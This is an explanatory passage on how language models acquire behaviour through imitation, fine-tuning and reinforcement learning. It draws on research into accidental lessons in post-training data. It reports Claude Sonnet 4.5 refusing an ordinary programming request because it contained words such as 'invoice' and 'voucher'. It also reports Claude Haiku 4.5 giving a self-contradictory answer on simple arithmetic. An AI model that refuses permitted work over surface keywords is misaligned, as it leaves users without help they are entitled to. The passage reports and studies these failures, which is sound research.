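Imitation provides most of a language model's starting behaviour. Pre-training teaches the model to imitate text by a huge number of authors, and supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of an assistant following instructions, writing code or declining a request. Sun and van der Schaar describe the training that usually follows. For qualities such as helpfulness, which are hard to measure, developers collect people's preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. In mathematics and programming, where software can check many results, reinforcement learning can reward correct answers directly and make the model better than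 its demonstrators.

Written principles can describe the intended character more explicitly than examples do. Anthropic sees its constitution for Claude as a step towards giving AI systems better role models than the hostile machines of science fiction. Anthropic also notes that developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and is unsure whether models will stay this close to human characters as post-training grows further.

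These later stages don't necessarily correct what the demonstrations taught by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers assemble training data from many separate collections, each meant to teach one behaviour. The examples show the behaviour but seldom show where it should stop. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5 + 8 = 13. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher".

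Murray and colleagues found these cases with a program that searches for failures, so the cases don't show how often users encounter them. Many of the failures persisted after rewording, which suggests they weren't flukes. Because Tülu 3 is an open model with published training data, the researchers could trace many of its odd responses to patterns in the supervised fine-tuning examples, such as a style of question that usually came with one kind of answer. Those patterns still affected the finished model after reinforcement learning.
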